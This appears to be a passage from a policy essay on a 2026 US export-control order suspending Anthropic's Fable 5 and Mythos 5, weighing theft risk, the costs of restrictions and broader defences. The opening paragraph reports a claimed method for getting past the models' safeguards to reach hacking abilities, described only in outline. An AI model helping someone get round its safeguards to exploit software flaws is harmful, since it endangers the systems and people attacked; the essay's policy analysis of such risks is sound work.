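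The government was worried about a way to bypass the models' safeguards. Mayer Brown cites public reports that an American company had told senior officials about a method of doing this to reach the models' full hacking abilities, such as finding unknown flaws and writing code to exploit them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives a milder account, in which the method amounted to asking the model to read a particular set of code and fix its flaws. Anthropic said this had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but it also said that the letter gave no details of the government's concern, so outsiders had little evidence to check its account against.

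The order was legally novel and open to challenge. Mayer Brown believes the Commerce Department had never before treated an AI model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The order also treated using a model over the internet as an export. In three published opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department had said that using cloud software was not an export, and Congress was considering a bill to give it power over such use. One customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the order exceeded the government's authority.

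On 26 June the department exempted some trusted organisations and Anthropic's foreign staff from the requirement for Mythos 5. DW reported that OpenAI also had to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first, at the government's request. On 30 June the department withdrew the controls on both Anthropic models, and Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July.

Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, who based the decision to lift the restrictions on a new assessment of the risk that the models would end up in the wrong hands. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that Anthropic had strengthened the safeguards. Anthropic had promised to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on rules for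 future models, according to techpartner.news' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. Lutnick kept the right to bring back the controls if Anthropic broke its promises or circumstances changed.

This episode is the best example for the argument from theft, because a foreign intelligence service with a stolen copy of Mythos 5 could have kept using it throughout those 18 days, while American hospitals and banks could not. But the order was aimed at people who used the models through Anthropic's service, and it stopped them. Nothing in the public record suggests that anyone had a stolen copy.

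### What restrictions cost

Anthropic says it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people when it had to switch the model off. Kapoor and Narayanan offer three signs that a government measure is extraordinary and needs an especially good justification: it acts on harm that hasn't happened yet, it burdens people who aren't responsible for the harm, and it bypasses normal lawmaking. The June order had all three. An order that covered only the riskiest abilities and gave Anthropic time to check who its customers were might have kept much of the benefit with a much smaller burden.

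Restrictions can also hurt defenders. In July 2026, closed models blocked Hugging Face's analysis of an attack. Kapoor and Narayanan point to automatic tools for finding software flaws, which have outperformed unaided people for years and are free to download. These tools became a mainstay for defenders, partly because defenders know their own systems better than attackers do. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the transition to such tools is painful. In the early years of the internet, teenagers could knock large shopping sites offline, and today schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended.

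They also expect restrictions to concentrate the market. If most software relies on a few models, one flaw can affect all of it, just as flaws in Microsoft Windows let worms spread in the 2000s. And if only a few companies may build advanced models, only their employees can study those models closely enough to make them safe.

The United States misjudged this kind of trade-off when it put export controls on encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations undid most of these restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping. The precedent is a fair warning about overreach, but encryption mostly protects its users, whereas a model that helps design a virus could endanger people who never use it.

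Restricting American models more tightly would probably also speed up American companies' adoption of Chinese open-weight models. Companies are choosing these models because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best closed ones, and the House committees found no American open-weight alternative that could compete on price and performance. The committees want the United States to build one, which is hard to reconcile with keeping capable weights from the public.

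Tight security has drawbacks even when it doesn't restrict customers' access. *Implications of the AI Security Gap* argues that security strong enough to stop a state would greatly slow all research, including research on making AI safe. Aschenbrenner thinks companies exaggerate the burden because each compares itself with its American competitors, and a firm that slows its work by 10% may fall behind them. If they all slowed by 10%, the United States would work at 90% of its former speed but keep a lead, which he considers far better than having China steal the whole lead.

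### Stronger security, slower development or broader defences

The value of stronger security against theft depends on whom a government wants to stop. In the first example of the delay calculation, cutting the chance of theft from 50% to 25% raises the thieving state's expected wait from two months to three, but everyone else's only from 3.6 months to 3.8. A government therefore has to justify the enormous expense of stopping a superpower mainly by its rivalry with that superpower. Cheaper measures against criminals and disgruntled employees do more to keep weights off the internet, since these people may be more likely than a state to publish or sell what they take.

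Hendrycks and colleagues would stop there. They believe that sealing American laboratories against China would be self-defeating and might alarm Beijing into sabotage, because a rival that can't see inside a project has to guess at its purpose. Aschenbrenner wants the laboratories sealed, with guarded data centres cut off from the internet, vetted staff and regular attacks by NSA testers. He thinks this security would take years to build, so work has to begin well before the models that need it exist. They disagree mainly about whether a large American lead would be safe. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one or two years would give the United States time to take care in developing superintelligence, AI far better than people at almost everything. Hendrycks and colleagues think China would act to stop it.

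The case for slower development is harder to judge, because the risk of theft weakens both the incentive to race and the ability to slow down without falling behind. Suppose a company expects to finish a model 12 months before its Chinese rivals, who have an 80% chance of stealing it at once. Its expected lead is only 2.4 months, so it gains less by cutting corners on safety, but it also has less room to delay. Aschenbrenner predicts that if powerful AI arrives before good security, the United States will have to either continue and effectively give the result to China, or wait and risk losing its lead.

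Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary halt because armies want the abilities that would trigger it and neither side could check that the other had stopped. Their objection doesn't apply to a more modest version, in which a company postpones training a particularly dangerous model until it can protect the weights, without asking anyone else to stop. That delay would make sense if rivals had little prospect of building the same model soon, but much less sense if three other companies were about to finish it.

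Broader defences work no matter where an attacker got the model. Kapoor and Narayanan recommend paying people to report software flaws, using AI to test the systems of hospitals and power companies, screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials. Hendrycks and colleagues also support DNA screening. Kapoor and Narayanan blame government for the slow progress on these defences. They need money from Congress and cooperation among many agencies, whereas the government can restrict one company with a single letter.

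Restrictions and defences complement each other as long as somebody uses the delay to build the defences. Four months helps much less in biology than in software. If a new defence against engineered viruses takes three years to build, even a model that nobody ever steals gives defenders only four of the 36 months they need. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want an international agreement never to publish the weights of models as capable as expert virologists, which would lengthen L. Kapoor and Narayanan would start with defences around the laboratories, suppliers and equipment that an attacker needs whatever model they use. That work can begin before anyone has trained the model.
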